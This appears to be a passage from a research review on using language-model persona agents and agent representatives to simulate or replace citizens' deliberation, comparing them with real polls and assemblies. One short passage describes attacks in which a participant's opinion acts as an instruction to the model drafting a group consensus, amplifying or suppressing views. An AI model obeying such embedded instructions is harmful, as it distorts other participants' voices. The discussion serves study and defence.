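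In the first Irish experiment, participants were paid to read a short text, yet 22% could not correctly say afterwards whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% could not recall the final decision. The main conclusions held among those who remembered everything, but voters who half-hear a news item probably pay even less attention.

No party or newspaper attacks the assembly in these scenarios, and respondents give their ratings within minutes. In British Columbia, the assembly's influence on voters had almost disappeared four years later. The experiments could therefore have measured real effects that would not last through a campaign.

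The samples may also be unusual. In Germann's Irish sample, 88% had heard of mini-publics, but only 20% of Goldberg and colleagues' Irish respondents said they knew about them. Different wording may explain much of this gap, since more people will have heard of something than will say they know about it, but one panel may also contain more people who follow politics.

In the experiments' favour, Germann points out that research on other ways of making decisions has found similar results in scenarios, field experiments and observational studies. One of the field experiments, in Indonesia, tested direct votes about local public projects. These similar results give some reason to trust the finding that people prefer referendums, but less reason to trust the findings about assemblies, which few people notice.

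Experiments attached to real assemblies can narrow the gap. Examples are the one in Luxembourg and one on the Dutch climate assembly, reported in Sipma and Jacobs's *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*. For now, the scenarios are good evidence of which of two otherwise similar processes people will think fairer, but poor evidence of how much a real assembly would raise a country's trust in its government.

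### Checks for a process without human members

Respondents in all these studies judged assemblies of people, so the results can't show whether the gains would remain if language models replaced the members. They do identify features that anyone proposing such a process can look for.

| Feature that affected people's judgement | What to check |
|---|---|
| The authority follows the advice | Can outsiders see every recommendation and what the authority did with it? |
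| The members match the public, including in their opinions | Before deliberation, are the agents' opinions within five percentage points of those in a good survey of the people affected? |
| Outsiders see the members as like themselves, or the membership as fair to everyone | After reading how the process worked, do people in each main group say that it represented them and others fairly? |
| The group is large and its majority clear | Does the result hold when a different model supplies the agents? |
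| An existing institution keeps the final decision | Who can reject the result, and can the people affected remove them? |

An operator can create as many agents as it likes, so the check on size needs a different form. Adding agents reduces errors due to chance, as adding people does. But a thousand agents running on one model will share that model's errors, so a majority of 900 to 100 among them could reflect a single mistake.

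Lafont's objection is a reason to also check whether someone who disagrees with the result can read the evidence and arguments behind it. The surveys did not test this. Reading them is easier for a simulation than for many human assemblies because the simulation has a transcript, but the arguments in the transcript may not explain why the model produced that result.

A small change to the Irish experiment would test acceptance directly. Researchers could ask people how a chatbot should handle a disputed subject, tell them the company had decided against their view, and vary whether human members, persona agents or nobody outside the company had advised it. They would also need to vary whether the company followed the advice, because people might forgive it more readily for ignoring a simulation than for ignoring a hundred citizens.

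## Whether simulated deliberation matches real deliberation

A simulated public can stand in for a real one only if it reaches roughly the conclusions that people would. Jang and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, asked whether persona agents start with the opinions of the population they represent, change their minds because of what other agents say, and follow the course of a real deliberative poll.

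### Personas and national surveys

The researchers used 640 invented Korean citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. These personas answered eight questions from two national surveys, four on the environment and four on the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as putting environmental protection or economic growth first.

With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the survey result by 31 percentage points on average. The other five models missed by 23 to 31 points. The personas' answers were far too uniform. Nearly all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% preferred tax breaks for families to cash, compared with 56%. Real opinion was fairly evenly divided on most of the eight questions,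 so guessing 50% every time would have missed by only nine points on average.

The personas were no better at predicting which groups hold which views. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as men and women, GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. Some of the real differences were tiny, but among the 39 larger than five points, the personas were right 14 times and wrong 19 times.

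People within a group also differ from one another, which gives them something to discuss. On the original questionnaires, which had up to nine options, two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region made the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time.

### Debates that end where monologues end

In the six-agent debates, Jang and colleagues privately asked each agent for its position after every round. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over the three rounds. The agents answered one another's points and gave more reasons as the debates went on, so a reader of the transcripts would probably conclude they were persuading each other.

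To check whether the agents influenced one another, the researchers also ran them as "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as they had after a debate. With or without a debate, an average of 5.7 out of six GPT-6-sol agents favoured putting the environment before growth. The biggest difference for that model was on tougher environmental penalties, which an average of 2.5 agents supported after a debate and about two after monologues. This was the only question on which its personas had been divided at the start. The agents therefore influenced one another somewhat, but mainly where the model had no strong leaning.

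The starting positions mattered little either. On six of seven questions, groups that began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split all finished close together. But when the researchers added one line to the prompt restating an agent's initial position, GPT-6-sol agents almost never changed position. Whoever runs such a simulation can therefore make agents change their minds half the time or hardly ever by leaving out or including that line.

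*Before You Poll with LLMs* found a similar problem with data from America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 American voters in 2019. The researchers built a persona for each voter, gave it a balanced policy briefing and compared how the personas' and voters' opinions changed. The real voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale of 0 to 10. It fell five to seven times as much among personas running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, barely changed with DeepSeek V3, and rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1.

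The researchers then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. Personas on GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change among voters who had deliberated. The main comparison is inexact because the voters had also met and talked, while the personas had not. But articles on these subjects give no reason to think better of the other party, so much of the movement in both studies seems to come from running the model again with more input text.

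### The Shin-Kori reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 on a promise to phase out nuclear power, which included scrapping two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The builders had already spent about $1.4 billion on them. After taking office, Moon's government suspended construction and put the decision to a deliberative poll.

Participedia, an online catalogue of participation exercises, describes the deliberation on the Shin-Kori reactors. Organisers surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from the 5,981 willing to take part, balancing them by sex, age and initial opinion of the reactors. Members received a 70-page book and video lectures by both sides, then met for three days in October 2017. Some complained that an hour was too short for a group of nine or ten to discuss each topic. The 471 who finished voted 59.5% to 40.5% to resume construction (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori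 reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

Jang and colleagues reran the poll with 498 agents, each given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one respondent to its first survey. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
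|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's verdict, and their final figures were 10 to 29 points away from the panel's. Sealed monologues again gave similar results.

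The table shows almost no change in the real panel because its figures leave out undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Much of this change happened at the three-day meeting. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) puts the number of undecided members at about 130 before the meeting and 13 after it. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning deepened the political divide among members on the issue. A simulation of this panel would need to predict how undecided people make up their minds. When simulated agents could reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

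The agents estimated the level of support for the reactors poorly but were better at ranking groups by their support. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models correctly identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Unlike the profiles in the earlier surveys, these agents' profiles included a party, and nuclear power divided the parties, which may explain the improvement over those surveys.

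When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume construction, so missing information about the outcome cannot explain their errors. Giving the plant a fictional name, to keep that information from affecting the answers, brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

Another experiment suggests that debate added so little because agents give less weight to arguments from other participants. The researchers showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When it was labeled as the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched sides. When the same words were attributed to another participant, between 10% and 57% did. Human assemblies bring people together mainly so that members can hear each other.

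The rerun was much less thorough than the real event. Each side's case was summarised in about 340 Korean characters, no experts answered questions, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Support for the reactors fell in five of the six models as soon as the agents read the summaries, so the wording may have favoured the case for halting. A more thorough simulation might have done better, but many operators would probably run one much like this because it is quick and cheap.

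### How Moon's government responded

According to Jung, Moon had said the government would follow the panel's decision "no matter what". Two days after the announcement, Moon promised to "quickly resume" construction and asked supporters of the original pledge to accept the result, World Nuclear News reported in *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The main recommendation ranks as full implementation on the ladder of uptake.

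In a separate question, 53.2% of the panel's members wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, which gave Moon some support for ruling out any other new reactors. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reports that some anti-nuclear groups were unhappy but many others said they would respect the decision. The main opposition party demanded an apology for the cost of the three-month suspension, about 100 billion won.

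Moon had campaigned on the opposite policy, which makes this one of the clearest cases against the sceptic's claim that authorities carry out only what they already wanted. The poll may still have been convenient, since supporters of the reactors put the cost of cancelling them at 2.8 trillion won and a public verdict gave him a way to drop an expensive promise. But the government had committed to following the result before it knew what it was, and a vote to halt the reactors would have bound it just as firmly.

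If Moon had consulted any of the six simulations instead, it would have endorsed his campaign pledge. An authority has little reason to question advice it agrees with, so such an error might never have been discovered.

### More agents do not remove bias

Persona agents are inexpensive, so it is tempting to use thousands of them. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and its population. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

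If 60% of the public supports a proposed rule for chatbots, the 95% margin of error for a random sample of 150 people is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/150), or about eight points. A typical assembly could therefore easily begin with between 52% and 68% in favour. For a sample of 10,000 people, the margin is about one point.

If 60% of the public supports the rule and 10,000 persona agents share a bias of 30 points against it, about the average error in the Korean surveys, the simulation will show about 30% support with a margin of error of one point. A million agents would give the same wrong answer with a margin of a tenth of a point. Asking two people at random would be about as accurate. Both would support the rule 36% of the time, one 48% of the time and neither 16% of the time, so the estimate would miss the true figure by 29 points on average.

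Human assemblies have biases too, but organisers can correct some of them by using quotas when they select members. Checking persona agents for bias requires surveying real people on the same question, which removes part of the saving from simulation.

Running several models side by side can reduce excessive agreement among simulated participants. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) assigned a set of value perspectives to agents that then chose among policies. When every agent ran on the same model, 70.9% made the same first choice in a child welfare scenario. Giving each perspective a different model reduced this to 46.1%. But using different models cannot correct an error they all share. In the Shin-Kori rerun, the six final results averaged 41% for resuming construction, still 18 points too low.

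### Good discussion scores and weak reasoning

A reader of a simulated debate sees the quality of the discussion, which is where language models do best. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, a system for simulating deliberations and comparing them with human ones. Its developers ran 1,980 five-agent discussions on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, using 11 model configurations, and scored them in two ways.

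One measure, AQuA, rates the text of a discussion for signs of quality, such as whether speakers give reasons and respect one another. The models averaged 2.94 and the human groups 2.98, a difference that chance could explain.

The other measure, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), compares members' views of an issue with the policies they prefer. Members rate statements about the issue, such as "a nuclear accident cannot be undone", and rank the policy options. For every pair of members, researchers calculate how closely they agree on the statements and on the options. A group scores well when these two levels of agreement match, so members can disagree about policy without lowering the score if they disagree about the issue to a similar degree. Two members who agree on all the statements but want opposite policies lower the score, because at least one of them has probably not connected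 their reasons to their conclusion.

Instructing the agents to follow deliberative norms raised the DRI by only 0.029. For individual topics, the gain was not statistically significant after correction, and on ethically complex topics the effect was negative. Many AI value decisions are ethically complex. The agents also had a much narrower range of perspectives than people, scoring 6.5 for diversity compared with 18.8. Human members' views converged as they talked, while the agents' views spread out.

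A discussion can score well even when its reasoning is weak, because a courteous paragraph with three good reasons gets the same marks whether or not anything in the debate led to it. Jang and colleagues had two other language models grade their transcripts. The sealed monologues scored at least as well as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on nearly every measure as groups in which some did. Two human graders agreed only weakly on how well speakers had justified their positions, so this kind of quality is hard to measure.

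A real assembly also brings together facts that different members know. *The Deliberative Illusion* describes a test in which researchers broke an issue into separate facts, gave different ones to different agents and tracked which remained in the discussion. Important facts gradually dropped out, and the agents' positions collapsed towards consensus. DelibSim's agents moved apart instead. The two systems measure different things, but the contrast suggests that whether a simulated group converges may depend heavily on its setup.

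### The best results for simulation

The most impressive evidence for simulation comes from agents built on long interviews. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to an agent. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the agents reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, their agent gets about 68% right. Agents given only demographic traits scored about 70% on the same measure, or 56% in this example.

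An interview therefore adds a good deal, probably because it records what the person thinks. But Park and colleagues tested only questionnaire answers and behaviour in simple economic games. An agent could pass those tests and still fail to predict how its subject would respond to a stranger's argument. Interviewing everyone also makes the method more like having real people brief their agents than like inventing a public from census data. Still, researchers are already simulating opinion on AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which cites the 85% figure, simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy.

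More recent work suggests that models can also predict differences between groups well. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published survey results, each for one demographic group. The model correctly predicted the direction of 84% of 382 group differences that were too large to be sampling noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, without this training, got 83% and 81% right, and a simple statistical method got 77%. On new questions, the two Claude models misplaced only three to four percent of a group's answers on average. Imam's company sells a simulation product based on the trained model, but its competitors also did well in these comparisons.

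These results differ from those of the Korean surveys, where models got the direction right about as often as chance, largely because the tasks differed. Imam gave each model the national result and asked how a particular group departed from it, whereas Jang and colleagues asked for opinions without giving a starting figure. In Imam's own example, a conventional estimate was that 9.3% of passengers would change their behaviour during a planned metro closure. The trained model predicted 11.8% when given that estimate and 45% without it. The closure has not happened, so nobody knows the right answer, but the model's prediction depended mostly on the number it was given. A simulated deliberation has no such number to start from, because the outcome is what the simulation is supposed to supply.

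Groups of agents can also improve on their members' initial answers. When Chuang and colleagues told agents to role-play Democrats or Republicans, the agents' beliefs became more accurate through discussion, as those of partisan human groups do. This supports simulated discussion of questions with a correct answer, but on a question of value, movement towards the answer the model tends to give does not show progress.

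Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* models agents on the patterns of reasoning that researchers observed among members of real citizens' assemblies. The aim is to represent every important way of thinking about an issue, including those that a small assembly lacks, rather than to match how many people hold each view. Such agents could be useful even if nobody knew how common each way of thinking was. However, the perspectives missing from the assembly would be the hardest to check, as with the rare backgrounds in Leike's proposal.

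### Could better models or richer data close the gap?

Newer models are not automatically more accurate. In the Korean surveys, GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points and the much older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. But Jang and colleagues ran both models without reasoning, and other evidence suggests that stronger models and more reasoning help.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared people's full sets of answers instead of single answers. They treated each person's replies to 100 survey questions as a point and measured the distance from real respondents to the nearest simulated one. They then divided that distance by the distance to the nearest other real respondent, focusing on the people the simulation covered worst. A score of one means that the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would. Six models scored between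 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. Drawing each answer independently from the real totals, which produces people with random combinations of opinions, scored closer to one, at 1.16 and 1.25.

Larger models, more reasoning and a fuller record of each simulated person's earlier answers narrowed the gap, but none did as well as a statistical model that also captured how answers go together. The statistical methods had access to the real results, so they serve as a benchmark rather than an alternative. Combinations of views matter in deliberation because a real assembly may include an environmentalist who favours nuclear power and who may change other members' minds.

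Richer data helps only if it contains evidence of what people think. Adding invented life stories to the Korean personas did not reduce the average error, which was 31 points compared with 30 for demographic traits alone. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes a more promising design, in which each agent receives about 175 survey answers from one real person.

Jang and colleagues tried a small version of this in the Shin-Kori rerun by telling each agent its respondent's actual first answer. Five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming construction, though they were still 5 to 8 points below the panel. Most of the improvement came from agents keeping the side they had been given. Agents for undecided respondents had no side to keep, and the real outcome depended on those respondents. Repeating the panel's opening figure of 57.0% would have missed the final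 result by about two points, a smaller error than any of the simulations produced.

None of this rules out a model trained on recordings of people deliberating, as Leike proposed. Neither Jang and colleagues nor *Before You Poll with LLMs* tested one. To show that such a model works, its developers would have to publish their forecast before a real assembly met, along with the prompts and the number of runs. This would ensure that the result was not in the model's training data and prevent the developers from choosing a favourable run. Imam took a similar precaution with the metro forecast, recording a digital fingerprint of the prediction and its scoring rule in advance.

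The forecast should then be more accurate than two simple alternatives. The first assumes that members keep their opening opinions, so a model can beat it only by predicting how people change their minds. The second has each simulated member speak without hearing the others, which would show whether the simulated discussion improves the forecast. The test should also include assemblies whose members changed their minds substantially, because a forecast of no change does well when opinions stay the same.

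Comparing a simulation with one human assembly would not be enough to test it. If support is 60%, two random groups of 150 people can differ by about 11 points through chance alone, which is the eight-point margin of error for one group multiplied by √2. Developers could therefore detect a 30-point error from a single assembly, but could not distinguish a five-point error from chance. They would need to forecast the results of dozens of assemblies, including some on how AI systems should behave, because accuracy on reactors or parental leave may not carry over to that topic.

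## How people judge AI agents that speak for them

An agent representative, unlike a persona agent, has a client who can judge whether it did its job. Anthis and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on what clients think. After their trials with invented personas, they ran an experiment with 746 Americans. Participants preferred being represented by an agent over briefing a single AI system, but on most measures they liked speaking for themselves best.

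### Three ways to divide a safety budget

The participants came from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey-takers, with quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation. Each went through three processes in random order, on a different subject each time. Every process ended with a safety budget divided among four priorities. When the subject was deepfakes, these included penalties for posting deepfakes and better tools for detecting them.

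In the "direct discussion", the participant typed messages in a group chat with four AI agents. Another model, the Policy Writer, redrafted the budget after each of three rounds. In the second process, an agent asked the participant three questions, then argued on their behalf with four other agents while the participant watched. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with invented people and drew up a budget alone. Anthis and colleagues treat this single-AI process as the status quo.

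At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. The averages were 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent representative and 6.1 for the single AI.

Participants generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Yet their judgements of its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking directly. People seem to want something from taking part that a more accurate agent would not give them, as Rountree and Gastil would expect. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Others liked having an agent because they found it hard to keep up with the AI agents on their own.

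Participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after watching their agent. Watching may teach people nearly as much as taking part. But nobody in the study answered twice without discussing or watching in between, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

### What the 68% and 82% figures measure

Anthis and colleagues report that agent representatives recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. If S, A and D are the average ratings for the single AI, the agent and direct discussion, the calculation is:

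recovery = (A − S) / (D − S)

An agent would score 0% if people rated it no better than the single AI, and 100% if they rated it as highly as direct discussion. The study used four measures, and the two headline figures come from the questionnaires participants filled in after each process. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agent minus single AI | Direct minus single AI | Recovery |
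|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Final 1–10 comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The two headline figures are the highest of the four. On fairness, the study detected no difference between the agent and direct discussion, but its margin of error allows a gap of up to 0.12 standard deviations. A gap that large would reduce the recovery to about 60%. The fairness questionnaire also asked whether the process was free of bias and used accurate information, which participants had little way to check.

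The percentages also depend on the conditions at each end of the scale. The lower end is a system that had interviewed the participant, so it already included some public input. The upper end is a short chat with AI agents, which has little in common with a weekend among other citizens. An 82% recovery therefore does not mean that agents provide 82% of the fairness of human deliberation. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but the study included no human discussion for them to use as a comparison.

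All the ratings came from people who had an agent in the discussion so, like surveys of assembly members, they are weak evidence of how non-participants will react. Almost everyone affected by a rule in a widely used chatbot would be a non-participant. No company had promised to adopt the budgets, so the result had no practical consequences. People in the Irish and Flemish experiments on human assemblies were at least asked to imagine that a real authority had made the decision. Participants might judge an agent more harshly after it lost an argument about their own job or personal data.

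Participants also did not test agents in the technical or confidential discussions that are central to the case for amplification, because Anthis and colleagues chose subjects that people could understand without training and used no confidential information.

### Unequal influence among agents

A client can be satisfied with an agent that has less influence than everyone else's. To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations among agents for invented personas, five to a group. They randomly varied the instructions each agent received, its place in the speaking order and the model it ran on. They then compared the persona's preferred budget, with shares *pᵢ*, to the group's final budget, with shares *qᵢ*:

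similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

If a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20. Half of that is 10, so the similarity is 90.

Personas had more influence when their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later in each round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent argued with structured logic or with simple emotional appeals made no detectable difference.

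A second run of 6,000 deliberations, with agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models, shows how large these effects can be.

| Change | Gain in similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Asking for the persona's preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
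| Running on the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

Each effect is small, but a client who understands the system can combine them. Messages ranged from about 5 to 100 words and cooperativeness from 1 to 10. If the effects are additive, a client who chose long messages, minimal cooperation and explicit percentages would end up about nine points closer to the final budget than one who chose the opposite. That is more than the average persona gained from having an agent in the group.

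Equal turns and aliases do not guarantee an equal voice, because a client who knows how to instruct an agent can gain an advantage. One kind of manipulation, exaggerating a client's demands, worked no better than stating them honestly.

An operator could remove much of the inequality by giving every agent the same word limit, rotating the speaking order and asking each client for percentages. Anthis and colleagues suggest a budget of turns that agents can use when they choose. Cooperativeness is harder to equalise, because some people have good reason to hold firm. Participants whose agents were less cooperative also liked having an agent more, compared with speaking for themselves, and one participant with a milder agent felt it was "steamrolled". If people could choose their agents, many would probably choose stubborn ones. If everyone did, the advantage might disappear, but the agents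 would be bargaining more than deliberating.

If clients bring their own agents, those who can afford a better model may have more influence. An operator can prevent this by running every agent on one model, but then all the agents share that model's errors. The operator could instead run each discussion several times, giving clients a different model each time, and average the results.

These figures come from simulated clients and measure influence against what each persona wanted beforehand. A real client might have changed their mind after hearing a good argument, in which case an agent that resisted that argument would have served them badly.

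Some participants may also try to manipulate the process. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied attacks in which someone writes an opinion that acts as an instruction to the model drafting a group's consensus. These attacks can amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the outcome. Their success depends on how opinion is divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. In the Google DeepMind experiment, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

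### Habermolt and the absent client

An agent saves its user time only if the user does not have to watch it. On Habermolt, a public website, agents deliberate for their users, mostly while the users are away. Low, Duys and colleagues, who built the site, report in *HABERMOLT* (2026) that it had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions by May 2026.

A Habermolt agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it has enough notes for, and writes an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and every agent ranks the proposals. A voting rule called the Schulze method compares the statements in pairs and picks a winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

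Agents that acted alone sounded too much alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all those agents had substantial notes. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

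Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who agree to such interviews may already have more distinctive views. Still, the pattern resembles the uniformity of the Korean persona agents. Low and colleagues suspect that when an agent has too little information about its user, the model's own leanings fill the gap. An agent representative working from general notes may therefore behave much like a persona agent, even though a real person briefed it.

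More specific information seems to help. In Brazil, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained models on volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The models were better at predicting unseen choices than a rule that people always favour their own side's policies. But predicting a choice between two written policies is easier than answering a new argument as the client would.

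Users rarely corrected their agents. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but the opinions were repetitive, so it is more likely that most never checked. Low and colleagues had tried to prompt them with a weekly email that showed each user the recent action by their agent most likely to misrepresent them.

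When a Habermolt user corrects an agent, the change usually reaches the agent's notes and so affects what it writes later. But the site does not correct similar opinions the agent has already submitted in other discussions, so the more discussions an agent has joined, the more errors its user has to find and fix by hand. The ability to object is the main safeguard that separates an agent representative from a simulation, and Habermolt's users mostly did not use it.

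The winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that the most representative statements gave policymakers little to act on. Habermolt's own method did best on representation, but its statements scored only 1.5 to 2.2 out of five for how easy they were to act on. Two language models gave these scores, and users might have disagreed with both. The models' ratings also sometimes differed sharply. One model rated statements from a method designed to produce specific wording as more representative than a baseline in 26% of comparisons, while the other did so in 87%.

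Vague statements can satisfy almost anyone, so satisfaction is a poor measure of representation. When agents wrote rules for swarms in the Google DeepMind trials, personas found their most-wanted rule in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in the policy of a group where they had no agent 69% of the time.

### The AI penalty

People who use Habermolt or complete a study about AI agents have already agreed to deal with AI, while others may stay away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each respondent read six short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as selecting participants, summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans.

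When humans did the task, 47.4% of answers showed some willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did. The share expecting good deliberation was also lower with AI, at 47.5% compared with 56.9%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this gap the "AI penalty". Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise contributions, organise arguments and combine opinions, which researchers consider some of its most promising uses. They were about as happy with AI fact-checkers as with human ones.

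Among the 761 respondents who had no interest in at least one of the AI versions, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and small or absent among those who saw benefits in AI or thought it could have humanlike qualities. Similarly, the American participants with positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with all three processes, and those who saw their agent as more humanlike liked it better relative to speaking for themselves.

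This is a particular problem for decisions about AI. If the people most worried about AI are the least willing to join a process that uses it, participants will be more favourable to AI than the public is. Quotas for age, sex and education would not correct this, but a quota for attitudes to AI might, if organisers could persuade enough worried people to take part.

The German respondents judged descriptions of discussions that AI helped to run, without using the technology themselves. The AI in these descriptions did not represent anyone, so the penalty for an agent that speaks in a person's place could be larger or smaller. Each respondent also saw both human and AI versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

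Experience with AI may reduce the penalty. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a study in which people rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one. However, only participants gave ratings, so the results exclude anyone the AI deterred from joining.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which using AI to contact people did not detectably reduce their willingness to participate. But people found the contact less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it. A company that consulted the public through agents might therefore attract enough participants and still damage its reputation.

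### What outsiders think of simulated citizens

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have asked people who took no part to judge a decision made by simulated citizens, which is the most direct evidence missing from the debate. Germann and colleagues asked outsiders about assemblies of human members. Graham (2026) compared citizens' assemblies with experts, public meetings, written consultations, polls and interest groups in an experiment with 2,376 people, but did not include a simulated public.

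The closest available evidence concerns AI that replaces politicians. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which Starke and Lünich asked Germans about political decisions made with different amounts of automation. They expected people to object partly because nobody would be clearly accountable for mistakes. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that respondents consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate and were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. A simulated assembly that only advised an elected parliament might therefore face less resistance than one that made the decisions itself. But the experiment predates today's chatbots, and people may feel differently about replacing politicians than about replacing fellow citizens.

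*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 181 people. Those on the losing side saw the decision as more legitimate when they could see the experiences that other participants had described. Participants wanted AI to collect and summarise what people said, but not to decide. There is still reason to expect trouble with a simulation that only advises. Persona agents can produce any number of moving stories, but people on the losing side may give them no weight once they learn that nobody lived through the events.

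Simulated opinion is already causing disputes among people who report on polls. The New Statesman (2026) reported that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses that came from AI personas created by the company Aaru. The polling site FiftyPlusOne refuses to include such results in its averages because it does not count a source that interviews no real people as a poll (*Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*). These are professional judgements about accuracy and method, and the wider public may not share them.

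If researchers repeat the Irish experiment with a chatbot's rules as the topic, they should therefore include agents briefed by real people, alongside human members and persona agents. If outsiders accepted the briefed agents almost as readily as the humans but rejected the personas, human involvement at the start might be enough to gain their acceptance. If they rejected both kinds of agent, developers could not solve the problem by interviewing more people. Researchers should also tell some respondents how often clients checked what their agents had said, since a briefing may reassure outsiders less once they learn that hardly any clients checked.

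## What AI developers and governments have done with public input on AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public how their AI systems should behave. In each case the company decided afterwards what to do with the answers, and the documented changes to released products are small. Governments have also started to consult panels of randomly selected citizens about AI, but the most prominent panel finished in November 2026, too recently to judge its uptake.

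### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through "Constitutional AI", in which a model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices then guide the training. Anthropic's employees wrote the original list of principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

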